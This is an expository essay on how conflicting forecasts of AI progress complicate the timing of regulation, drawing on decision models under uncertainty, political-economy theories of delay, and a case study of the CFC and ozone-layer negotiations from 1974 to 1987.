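# Rival forecasts of AI progress and the timing of policy

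## What rival forecasts are and why several can be defended at once

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) differ by years, and some by decades, even among people who build or study AI systems for a living. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that researchers' opinions on the pace of AI "diverge wildly", and they contrast two publications from 2025. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, as electricity did.

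This disagreement is harder for lawmakers than for researchers, because a statute takes years to draft, pass and apply, and whoever writes it has to assume something about the AI systems that will exist when it takes effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts, call this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The review considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. A law written for one of these scenarios could be useless or a nuisance in another.

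A *capability forecast* is a dated or probabilistic claim about what AI systems will be able to do. It is *defensible* if it fits the evidence available when someone makes it and rests on a stated method. It can be defensible whether or not it later comes true, just as a 30% chance of rain can be a sound forecast on a day when it rains. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a named level of capability.

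The level people name most often is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the US research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other forecasters require more, such as AI that equals the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers cannot tell which step took them into the cloud, but they were right to expect it and pack a rope when they planned their route. On that view, AGI is still worth forecasting even though it is vaguely defined, but the vagueness becomes a bigger problem as AGI gets closer.

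*Lead time* is the time between deciding on a measure and the measure taking effect. Sarma and colleagues give the example of labour policy, where better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years of legislative and administrative work. If AI displaces workers sooner than that, the help will come late, even if everybody agreed on it today. A *policy stall* is a period in which decision-makers put off a decision on a recognised risk while the dispute over the risk continues. The term does not imply that the delay is a mistake, since the decision may turn out to be unnecessary.

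### Why early data fit several growth paths

In an invented example, one forecaster expects the number of units of a new device in use to double every 3 months, and another expects it to double every 7. If the number starts at 1, after $t$ months it is $2^{t/3}$ on the fast path and $2^{t/7}$ on the slow one.

| Months elapsed | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 7 months | Fast path divided by slow path |
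|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 21 | 128 | 8 | 16 |

After 3 months the forecasts are 2.0 and about 1.35. If the count can be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a reading of 1.6 means the true value is anywhere between about 1.1 and 2.4, which fits both forecasts. After about six months, the forecasts are too far apart for a single reading to fit both. By month 21 they are 128 and 8, and the difference is obvious even with that much error.

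Lead time makes this a problem for policy. Suppose the devices do harm once there are 100 times as many as at the start, and a law on them takes 18 months to come into force. The number of devices reaches that level just before month 20 on the fast path and after almost four years on the slow path. For the law to be in force in time on the fast path, the legislature has to decide by about month 2, when the fast forecast is 1.6 times the starting number and the slow forecast is 1.2 times. If it waits until month 6 for clearer readings and the fast path is right, the law comes into force in month 24, when there are 256 times as many devices as at the start. If it decides in month 2 and the slow path is right, somebody bears the burden of the law for more than two years before it is needed.

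Both of these paths are exponential, which is the easy case. Real growth usually stops somewhere. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, studied S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. The standard one, the logistic curve, follows the equation

$$y'(t) = k\left(1 - \frac{y(t)}{L}\right)y(t)$$

where $k$ is the growth rate and $L$ the ceiling. While $y$ is far below $L$, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost a pure exponential. Early measurements therefore reveal a good deal about $k$ and next to nothing about $L$. Sandberg and his co-authors also construct a curve on which the brake does not act at all until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Applied to the 3-month doubling above, a ceiling of 16 and a ceiling of 1,000 give exactly the same figures for the first nine months. Even perfect measurements would not help.

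The same paper reports that forecasters who fit S-curves to unfinished growth tend to put the bend close to the present. Its main example is oil. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production went on rising. *Characterizing the Initial Phase of Epidemic Growth on some Empirical Networks* (2017) describes a related difficulty in epidemics, where researchers who see only a few generations of infection often cannot tell slow exponential growth from polynomial growth. Forecasters who simply extend the exponential are assuming that the ceiling is far away, and they have equally little evidence for that.

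### Where honest disagreement comes from

People can disagree about AI timelines in good faith for four main reasons. They forecast different things under the same name, fit trends to different periods, use different methods, and start from different beliefs.

Changing only the definition of the target can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. The two targets sound similar, so part of that gap probably reflects the wording of the questions. Other forecasts differ because they predict different events. An AI capability may first exist in a laboratory, then go into wide use, and only later change the economy. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first of these stages and economists the last. Someone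 who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

Two people who agree on the target can still base their forecasts on different periods of past data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tracks the *time horizon* of AI models, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. When METR used only the data from 2024 and 2025, its projected date for month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier. METR (2026) reports a *doubling time* (how long a growing quantity takes to double) of 196 days for the full series and makes a separate comparison from 2023 on. Either choice can be defended. A long series has more data points and is less affected by one good year, while a short one reflects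 how developers build AI now. Choosing between them requires a judgement about whether something lasting has changed, which the trend line does not show.

Forecasts based on the same data can differ because their methods differ. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) accepts METR's trend but ties it to the growth of compute, the computing power that developers use for AI. Under the compute projection of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the paper's model has AI reaching month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend would. The model assumes that software alone cannot drive a runaway acceleration, so a reader who thinks such an acceleration is likely has no reason to accept the seven-year delay.

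Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures and found that growth had passed its steepest point in June 2025. They offered this as a sign of how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they conceded that nobody could rule out either path from the data alone. As a prediction it has done badly so far. The METR series that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed runs to May 2026, and they do not dispute that it grows exponentially. The S-curve was still defensible in the sense used here: it fitted the data of its day and its method was open to inspection. (It also put the bend close to the last data points, which is the habit that the work on sigmoids warns about.)

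Even measuring present progress depends on a statistical model. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so a rise in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Starting beliefs are the most persistent of the four sources. Suppose one forecaster begins 80% sure that the invented quantity is on the fast path, and another only 20% sure. Both see a reading that is twice as likely on the fast path as on the slow one. Under Bayes' rule, each doubles the odds of the fast path. The first forecaster goes from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89%, and the second from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the gap between them has shrunk only from 60 percentage points to 56. Evidence a hundred times as likely on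 the fast path would bring both above 95%, but early data are rarely that strong.

AI forecasts depend partly on whether the forecaster believes that present methods can reach AGI with more compute and data or that someone must first invent something new. Some models also depend on how much computation the human brain does, and estimates of that vary by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

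Some of the disagreement between forecasts is only apparent. A careful forecast spreads probabilities over many years, and people quote different parts of it. One person may say that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord points out that both statements can be true of a single forecast, and that both are true of his own. However, a wide spread doesn't entitle anyone to pick the year they like best. In Forethought's essay, Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts consider that outcome credible too.

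### Disputes that a better forecast would not end

Suppose the argument about growth ended tomorrow and everyone accepted the 3-month doubling. The decision could still stall.

People may disagree about harm. Sarma and colleagues note that whether a new AI capability helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on practical obstacles outside the computer. A capability forecast does not cover those obstacles. They also cite a tournament that brought specialists together with "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-term questions. After months of structured deliberation, the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI.

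People who agree about the harm may still disagree about a measure's drawbacks. A rule that arrives too soon can burden start-ups more than large firms, and it can discourage research, a loss nobody can count because the research never happens. The harm from a missing safeguard is easier to see, at least after an accident. People who weigh these effects differently will want different rules even when they accept the same forecast.

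People may also disagree about values. A government official and a venture capitalist can agree on the dates, the estimated harm and the cost, but still weigh security and innovation differently, and no measurement could show that either is wrong.

Any one of these disputes can delay a decision, and people mix them together in public argument. A company that dislikes the cost of a rule may find it easier to attack the forecast behind it, while an advocate who would want the rule on any timeline may cite the shortest one available. Better forecasting helps only with the part of the dispute that concerns capability. But policymakers don't always need to agree on a forecast before acting. Defence planners, for example, routinely prepare for contingencies whose probability they still dispute.

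### How the cases were chosen

In the historical cases, as in the AI debate, informed people disputed how fast something would grow or how much harm it did, and responding took years. For chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer, part of the dispute was about how fast production would grow. The cases differ in how they turned out. In the Pacific Northwest of the United States, planners acted on a forecast of high electricity demand that proved wrong. Without a case like this, the comparison would make early action look safer than it is, because people mostly remember the delays in which the warning came true. The tobacco and climate change cases also involve *organised doubt*, a deliberate effort by an interested party to make evidence look less settled than it is.

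A few hand-picked cases let us examine closely who delayed, on what grounds, and what ended the delay, but they cannot show how often governments act too early or too late. The AI cases start with the forecasts and then turn to people who had to make decisions while those forecasts conflicted: legislators in California, the federal government and its lobbyists in Washington, and the drafters of rules that depend on a *trigger*. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that brings a rule or safeguard into force.

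## When waiting for a better forecast makes sense, and how it turns into a stall

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out when it makes sense to delay an irreversible decision, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the argument for a tract of wild land. A planner can permanently develop the land now, or leave it wild and choose again later, when the value of each use has become clear.

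In an invented example, building on wild land now earns 1 immediately. Later, developed land will be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances, and wild land will be worth 4. A planner who compares only averages will build now, because developed land is worth 5 on average and the early 1 brings the total to 6, compared with 4 for wild land. A planner who waits will build if developed land turns out to be worth 10 and otherwise leave the land wild. This averages 7, so waiting is better.

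Fisher calls the gain from learning *option value*:

$$E\big[\max\{B(0,\theta),\,B(1,\theta)\}\big]-\max\big\{E[B(0,\theta)],\,E[B(1,\theta)]\big\}$$

$B(0,\theta)$ is the later value of wild land, $B(1,\theta)$ is the later value of developed land, $\theta$ stands for the facts still unknown, and $E$ is the average over them. In the example, the difference is 7 − 5 = 2. The difference is never negative, because a planner can always ignore new information. It doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk.

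Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, gave experimental subjects a version of this choice. Their data strongly supported Henry's prediction that people commit themselves less now when they expect to learn more later.

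Waiting is not always the better choice. If building now brought in 3 instead of 1, the total would be 8, and the planner should build. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) gives the rule that a firm should invest once the cost of deferring the project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Here, the *option value of waiting* means the gain from deciding later with better information minus the loss from the delay. Unlike Fisher's measure, it can be negative. With an early income of 1 it is 7 − 6 = 1, and with 3 it is 7 − 8 = −1.

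Fisher also points out that waiting has value only because the planner learns more in the meantime. Sometimes the only way to learn is to go ahead. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example, that the argument for waiting can then disappear. Rules have the same problem, since lawmakers learn little about how a rule works in practice until people have to follow it.

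### Which mistake is harder to undo

In the example of the wild land, only building is irreversible. A regulator usually faces irreversible effects whether it waits or acts. The harm from waiting may be permanent, but acting makes companies spend money they can't recover on equipment and procedures, and the rule itself may be hard to repeal.

The second effect supports a serious case for waiting. The economist Charles Sims notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility favour looser environmental policy, and that their effect is often larger than that of irreversible damage. Sims re-examines this result for damage that becomes irreversible past a tipping point. Whether the result applies to AI depends on the rule. A duty to report accidents is easy to drop, whereas a licensing system creates an agency, specialists and licence holders who may all want to keep it.

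The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued the other side. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should pay something now for an "option" to prevent it later. He also defends a modest version of the precautionary principle. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he finds sensible the 1992 Rio Declaration's statement that governments should not put off cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is unsettled. The declaration leaves open which measures are cost-effective, and people usually disagree about that.

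Delay can also make control harder. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what needs changing. By the time people do know, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a political reason: people and institutions adjust to the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct control. The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe for AI is closely related.

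Collingridge distrusted attempts to predict a technology's social effects and preferred decisions that people can correct later. He didn't conclude that governments should always act early. His preference for correctable decisions is as much a reason for caution in making rules as in developing technology, because a rule written in ignorance may also become entrenched.

### A model with two forecasters

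A small model shows how much of the choice depends on the forecast and how much on other things. A government can act now at cost $C$, which prevents the harm. Or it can wait. If growth is slow, waiting costs nothing. If growth is fast, which has probability $p$, a harm of size $D$ is on its way. With probability $q$ a warning comes in time, and the government then pays $C$ and avoids a fraction $f$ of the harm. With probability $1-q$ no warning comes and it suffers all of $D$. The expected loss from waiting is

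$$p\,[\,q(C+(1-f)D)+(1-q)D\,]$$

Let acting cost 1 and the harm be 10. Suppose a timely warning comes one time in five ($q=0.2$), and a late response avoids half of the harm ($f=0.5$). If growth is fast, the government loses 1 + 5 = 6 with a warning and 10 without one, for an average of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.2. If the probability of fast growth is $p$, the expected loss from waiting is $9.2p$. The government should therefore act now if $9.2p$ is greater than 1, which means $p$ is above about 0.11.

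Someone who gives fast growth a 5% chance expects to lose 0.46 by waiting, and so waits, while someone who gives it a 40% chance expects to lose 3.68, and so acts. Both reason correctly, and they choose opposite policies even though they agree about the cost, the harm and the quality of the warnings.

Neither has to change the forecast for them to agree, however. Collecting terms turns the expected loss into

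$$p\,[\,D-q(fD-C)\,]$$

The term $fD-C$ is the saving from a late response minus its cost, and $q$ is the chance that the government will be able to make one. Because the two are multiplied, raising one achieves little if the other is small.

| Chance of a timely warning ($q$) | Share of harm a late response avoids ($f$) | Expected loss from waiting | Act if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 9.2p | 0.11 |
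| 0.95 | 0.5 | 6.2p | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 8.3p | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.9p | 0.52 |

When warnings are almost certain and late responses are almost fully effective, the person at 40% also waits. So evidence about monitoring and emergency powers can justify waiting, without any claim that AI progress will be slow. The usual argument that forecasts are unreliable doesn't provide this evidence. If anything, people who struggle to tell fast growth from slow growth should expect $q$ to be low.

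Lead time affects $f$. A government that gets a warning two months before the harm but needs 18 months to bring a law into force avoids little of the harm in those 18 months. If the delay reduces $f$ below 0.1, a late response saves less than it costs, so the warning is worthless.

The same example can illustrate the Collingridge dilemma. Suppose that waiting for clearer evidence raises the chance of a warning from 0.2 to 0.8, but the technology spreads in the meantime, so the share of the harm that a late response avoids falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The expected loss from waiting is $10-0.8\times(2-1)=9.2$ times $p$, the same as before, so the government is no better off despite knowing far more.

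If better monitoring raises $q$ from 0.2 to 0.8 without adding delay, and $f$ stays at 0.5, the expected loss from waiting falls from $9.2p$ to $6.8p$. Monitoring is therefore worth $2.4p$ to anyone who is waiting. The person at 5% gains 0.12, so at a price of 0.1 it is worth buying even for them. For the person at 40%, waiting with better monitoring still has an expected loss of 2.72, so acting now remains better. At that price, waiting with better monitoring is the best of the three choices for anyone who puts the probability of fast growth between roughly 4% and 13%. That range includes people just above the old threshold of 11%, who would otherwise have wanted to act at once.

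The model leaves out several things that could change these answers, and they don't all push the same way.

The calculation above assumes no false alarms. Suppose instead that when growth is slow, a false warning comes one time in five, and the government then loses 1 by acting needlessly. Waiting becomes less attractive, and the threshold for acting now drops from 11% to about 9%. False alarms also reduce the value of better monitoring. If the better system adds a 10% chance of a false alarm when growth is slow, someone who gives fast growth a 5% chance loses 0.095 through false alarms and gains 0.12 through earlier warnings. The net gain of 0.025 is less than the system's price of 0.1.

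The calculation also assumes that an early rule works. If a rule written today would prevent only half of the harm, acting now costs $1+5p$, and the threshold rises to about 24%. If the rule works but has side effects that double its cost, and a later rule would avoid them, the threshold is about 22%. Anyone who thinks lawmakers understand too little about AI to write a good rule should therefore demand a higher probability before acting. But the person who puts the probability at 40% would still act in either case.

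People also dispute the size of the harm, $D$. If $D$ is 2 instead of 10, the expected harm from waiting is $2p$, and even the person at 40% waits. Others could easily mistake this person for someone who doubts the fast forecast.

### Measures that do tolerably well on every forecast

So far the government has had to act fully or hardly at all. Real governments have choices in between, and *robust decision making*, a method developed at RAND, is meant to find good ones. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) examines a very large number of plausible futures instead of trying to predict the long-term future. It looks for near-term measures that do reasonably well across them, often ones that people can adapt as they learn.

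Preparation would be one such measure in the model. Suppose the government pays for better monitoring, drafts emergency rules and trains staff to apply them, at a total cost of 0.3, so that $q$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.95. The table gives the loss on each path and the expected loss for each forecaster.

| Choice | Slow growth | Fast growth | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
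| Act now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 9.2 | 0.46 | 3.68 |
| Monitor and wait | 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.44 | 2.82 |
| Monitor, prepare and wait | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.46 | 1.58 |

Nobody in the table ranks preparation first. The person at 5% slightly prefers monitoring alone, and the person at 40% still wants to act now. But for the person at 5%, the loss from preparation is only 0.02 higher than from monitoring alone, and for the person at 40%, it is less than half the loss from plain waiting. They could settle on preparation without agreeing about growth. Whether that is a good compromise depends on who is right, since on the fast path preparation is still much worse than acting at once.

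A measure can also adjust itself. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which cuts emissions but keeps the cuts from becoming too expensive. The valve reduces the damage if the policy proves stricter than necessary. But somebody still has to decide which futures to examine and how large a loss is tolerable, and a person who considers fast AI progress absurd will leave it out.

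### Why a group stalls where one person would decide

Someone with good reasons to wait can say roughly what would end the wait. The person who puts fast growth at 5% starts with odds of 1:19. A reading that is twice as likely on the fast path as on the slow one moves the odds to 2:19, and a second such reading moves them to 4:19, or about 17%. That is above the 11% threshold, so this person acts. Legislatures and coalitions can keep waiting well past this point, even if most of their members reason this way.

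Waiting can turn into a stall partly because doing nothing is the default. A bill that fails leaves the old law in place, so nobody has to assemble a majority for delay. Popper and colleagues observe that decision-makers who rely on frameworks such as cost-benefit analysis under deep uncertainty often end up doing nothing, or take steps that make the long-term outlook worse. Politicians also have a motive to delay. Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) warns of unjustified delay when the costs of a precaution fall now and the benefits come much later. A minister who funds preparation this year may be out of office before anyone knows whether it was needed.

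Action takes longer when several bodies have to agree. Suppose three bodies put the probability of fast growth at 1%, 5% and 40%, and each acts above 11%. If a majority is enough, they act after two of the readings described above. If all three must consent, they need four, because the most sceptical body's odds have to rise from 1:99 to 16:99, or about 14%. With one reading every three months, the difference is half a year. The most sceptical body may be right, and requiring broad consent protects people from hasty rules, but it also makes the date depend on that body instead of the typical one.

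#### Not knowing who will gain

A majority can even reject a measure that would benefit a majority. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows this with an economy that can be pictured as 100 workers. Forty work in an industry that a trade reform will certainly help. The other 60 work in an industry that it will hurt, but 20 of them will move to the growing industry and gain. In total, 60 workers gain 0.2 each and 40 lose 0.2 each.

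If the 60 workers in the declining industry knew their own futures, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. They know only that one in three of them will gain, so each expects $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.2)-\tfrac{2}{3}(0.2)$, or about −0.067, and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40. This can happen even if nobody is irrational or afraid of risk, and even if everyone knows that the reform would be popular afterwards.

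Voters may also adopt a reform that most of them come to regret. But after adoption they learn who gained and who lost, and can repeal it. If they reject a reform, they learn nothing new, and in the model they reject it again whenever it comes up. Fernandez and Rodrik suggest that this explains why business groups in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed trade reforms and then became their firmest defenders.

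The asymmetry may be weaker than it looks. A later comment on the model, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), points out that an adopted reform gives people a reason to move into the activities that benefit from it. They then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known the outcome in advance. This strengthens the worry that an unnecessary rule will stay in place.

A separate problem is that the public may sympathise more with losers whose identities it knows. The economist Anne Krueger calls this "identity bias", and Fernandez and Rodrik distinguish it from their own result. A rule on AI would often have this effect. The company that has to delay a product knows what the rule cost it, but people who avoid an accident because of the rule will probably never find out. Small groups with much at stake also find it easier to organise than a large public in which each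 person has a little to gain.

#### Waiting for the other side to pay

Delay can continue even after people agree about the risk. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, studied governments that let deficits and inflation grow although everyone agreed this had to stop. In France, Germany and Italy after the First World War, the parties fought over who would pay. The right wanted proportional income taxes and indirect taxes, while the left wanted levies on capital and more progressive income taxes.

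Alesina and Drazen model this as a *war of attrition*, a contest in which each side tries to outlast the other. Both sides suffer from the delay, but neither knows how much the other suffers. Whoever gives in first bears the larger share of the cost. A side holds out until

$$\text{cost of holding out a little longer}=\text{chance that the rival gives in meanwhile}\times\text{gain if it does}$$

If a side loses 1 for each month of delay and would gain 10 if its rival gave in, it should hold out while the chance of the rival giving in that month is above 10%. This chance may be high at first, because the delay might be hurting the rival badly. The longer the rival holds out, the less believable it is that the rival is badly hurt, and eventually one side concedes.

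Under this rule, two sides that would share the burden equally settle at once, because neither gains by holding out. The more unequal the shares, the longer the expected delay. A single decision-maker would act immediately, having nobody else to shift the burden to. If everyone knew which side suffered more from delay, that side would give in immediately. Countries whose institutions make it harder for opponents to veto a programme should settle earlier. A programme that failed once can pass later with hardly any changes, as the French prime minister Raymond Poincaré's did in 1926, two years after a similar attempt failed.

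Alesina and Drazen expect the same contest over any policy that divides its costs unequally. Their account fits only part of the AI debate, because many participants dispute the need to act at all. It could apply to those who accept that some rule is coming but disagree about whether developers, their customers or the public should pay for it. More evidence about AI progress wouldn't settle that disagreement, though it might make prolonging it more harmful.

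#### Choosing a convenient expert

Conflicting forecasts make all of these delays easier to defend in public. If the threshold for acting is 11% and defensible forecasts run from 5% to 40%, an official who wants to wait and one who wants to act can each accurately cite an honest, competent expert. An outsider who hears only the chosen forecast cannot tell whether the official found it persuasive or picked it to support a decision already made.

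The official's response to proposals to learn more is a more revealing sign. An official who is waiting for information has a reason to fund monitoring that is cheap and produces few false alarms, but one who gains from the delay itself has a reason to oppose it, because a clear warning would end the delay.

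## The ozone layer: disputed growth rates for CFCs, 1974–1987

Governments argued for more than a decade about whether to limit CFCs. They never agreed on how fast CFC use would grow, but in 1987 they signed a treaty to cut production.

CFCs don't burn, aren't toxic and hardly react with anything, so companies put them in spray cans, refrigerators, car air conditioners and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, of the University of California, Irvine, proposed that this stability made them dangerous. As Nangle (1989) explains in *Stratospheric Ozone*, nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs, so they survive for up to 120 years and slowly rise into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms, each of which destroys many ozone molecules.

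Ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and could damage crops. Rowland and Molina warned of an eventual loss of about 20 to 30%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (February 1986). In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a loss of even 1% would cause between 12,000 and 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

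### The spray-can ban and the pause after it

The academy backed Rowland and Molina's hypothesis in 1976. Two years later, according to a White House review of environmental policy, the United States and several other countries banned non-essential spray cans that contained CFCs. World demand fell for a while, then rose again as companies found new uses. In October 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it was considering wider limits on CFCs. The Reagan administration, which took office three months later, did not pursue them.

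Waiting to learn more before acting was easy to defend in those years, and the case that the spray-can ban had been hasty was stronger in 1984 than in 1978. The academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss fell from 5–9% in 1982 to 2–4% in 1984. Chemists were measuring the speed of reactions in the stratosphere more accurately, and most of the new measurements happened to lower the estimate. Nangle reports that production of the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, had peaked in 1974 and was still slightly below that peak in 1986.

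Rowland later complained to the Los Angeles Times that the CFC industry "jumped all over those low numbers", but the estimates were widely accepted, and quoting them was hardly an organised effort to spread doubt. The estimates applied only if companies kept releasing CFCs at a constant rate, a weakness that was easy to miss.

### What growth did to the estimates

The Los Angeles Times reported that an EPA study of April 1985 was the first to allow for rising CFC production. If production grew by 2.5% a year, the EPA predicted, the ozone layer would lose 26% by 2075. At 4.5% a year, the loss could reach 60% by the middle of the 21st century. Many scientists thought these figures too high. Donald Wuebbles, who modelled the atmosphere at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, calculated smaller losses, but they also increased with production. A draft NASA assessment instead assumed that releases would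 stay at their 1980 level, and predicted an average loss of 4.9 to 9.4% over the next century.

Because growth compounds, a difference of two percentage points in the annual rate could matter a great deal. CFC production in 2050 would be 5 times its 1985 level if it grew by 2.5% a year, and 17 times if it grew by 4.5%. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) cites estimates that the effects on health would be 90% greater if emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%.

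Past data supported several growth rates. CFC-11 and CFC-12 production grew by 8.7% a year from 1960 to 1974, then fell and recovered, with almost no overall growth between 1974 and 1986. In 1983 and 1984 production grew by 7% a year, according to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body, while Wuebbles put growth at about 10% in each of the last three years. RAND expected about 3% a year for at least the next decade. The estimated rate depended on where the forecaster started the trend, as it does with AI time horizons. Nobody could fully check the world total, because the Soviet Union and its allies had never disclosed how much they made.

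When 43 countries met in Vienna in March 1985, the United States wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred a limit on production capacity. Each had already adopted its own proposal at home. Richard Benedick, a senior US diplomat, later said that each bloc was telling the other to copy what it had done. His remarks were printed in the *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The dispute resembled Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition, since each side was holding out for the measure that would cost it least. The Vienna Convention committed its signatories to do research and exchange information, but did not limit CFCs. UNEP then organised two workshops to prepare for another attempt.

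### Rome: eleven papers and no agreed rate

The first workshop met in Rome in May 1986. The minutes, UNEP's *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986), identify most of the speakers, so we can see who defended which forecast and why.

Even current production was uncertain. UNEP had sent more than 170 requests for data and received 18 replies. The session's chairman thought the industry's figures covered 80 to 85% of world production, but a French delegate, Maurice Verhille, asked how anyone could know that with so few replies. Daniel Dudek of the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, pointed out that collecting data takes time and money, and that people can often decide without complete certainty.

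A Dutch delegate raised the 7% growth in CFCs in 1983 and 1984. John Mills, of the European chemical manufacturers' association CEFIC, replied that two years were no guide to the long term, and the session summary adopted his point. John Hoffman of the EPA had 20 years of data, which showed that CFC use outside spray cans had risen closely in line with national income in the United States, in other rich countries and in the world as a whole. Leaving out spray cans made sense if their decline was a one-off, but it also removed the main evidence that CFC use could fall.

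The workshop's 11 papers on future demand used two kinds of method. A *bottom-up* forecast adds up the expected use in each product, such as refrigerators or foam cushions, and allows for substitutes and regulation. This requires a lot of data. A *top-down* forecast starts from totals, for example by applying the past relationship between national income and CFC use to expected economic growth, with an adjustment for new technology. It depends heavily on that relationship continuing.

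Michael Gibbs, of the American consultancy ICF, summarised the papers. He found the projections for CFC-11 and CFC-12 close enough to combine. After trying four ways of combining them, he proposed three annual growth rates, averaged over 65 years: 1.2%, 2.5% and 3.8%. The second workshop would use these rates to test possible controls.

European industry and the British delegation objected. Bentley of CEFIC said that forecasts based on past correlations were seldom accurate more than five years ahead, and that no model of past CFC production had passed the standard statistical tests. Veljanovski, for Britain, argued that demand depended on prices, which nobody could predict even as far as 2000. Brian Joyner, a British delegate who worked for I.S.C. Chemicals, doubted that developing countries would follow the same path as rich ones. He added that companies normally revised their own five-year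 forecasts every year.

Some of the objections came from American industry. Strobach, who spoke for the International Chamber of Commerce, knew of no plans to expand CFC-11 or CFC-12 capacity in the United States, Europe or Japan. He also warned that any growth rates the workshop chose would acquire a special status because they came from a UN meeting.

Hoffman denied that EPA had simply extended a trend. Its scenarios assumed that economies would use less CFC per unit of income over time, and their range widened in later years to reflect greater uncertainty. Frank Camm of RAND said that the forecasters had allowed for substitutes and product life cycles, and that governments needed some hypothesis to test their policies against. The Swedish delegate, Ingrid Kokeritz, argued that products already on sale would release CFCs for years, and that countries would take a long time to negotiate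 an agreement and carry it out.

A model of the ozone layer needs a figure for CFC releases in every future year, so the modellers had to assume some growth rate, even though the critics were right that nobody could forecast demand for 65 years with any confidence. Leaving out growth meant forecasting zero growth, which was lower than any of the long-range projections that Nangle reports (0.2 to 4.7% a year).

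Mills said companies would hesitate to invest in new CFC plants or new uses as long as they expected more regulation. If so, growth might be slow because governments were threatening to limit it, and a government that dropped the threat because of a low forecast could make the forecast wrong. But participants at the second workshop noted that talk of a freeze on capacity also gave countries a reason to build plants before the freeze took effect.

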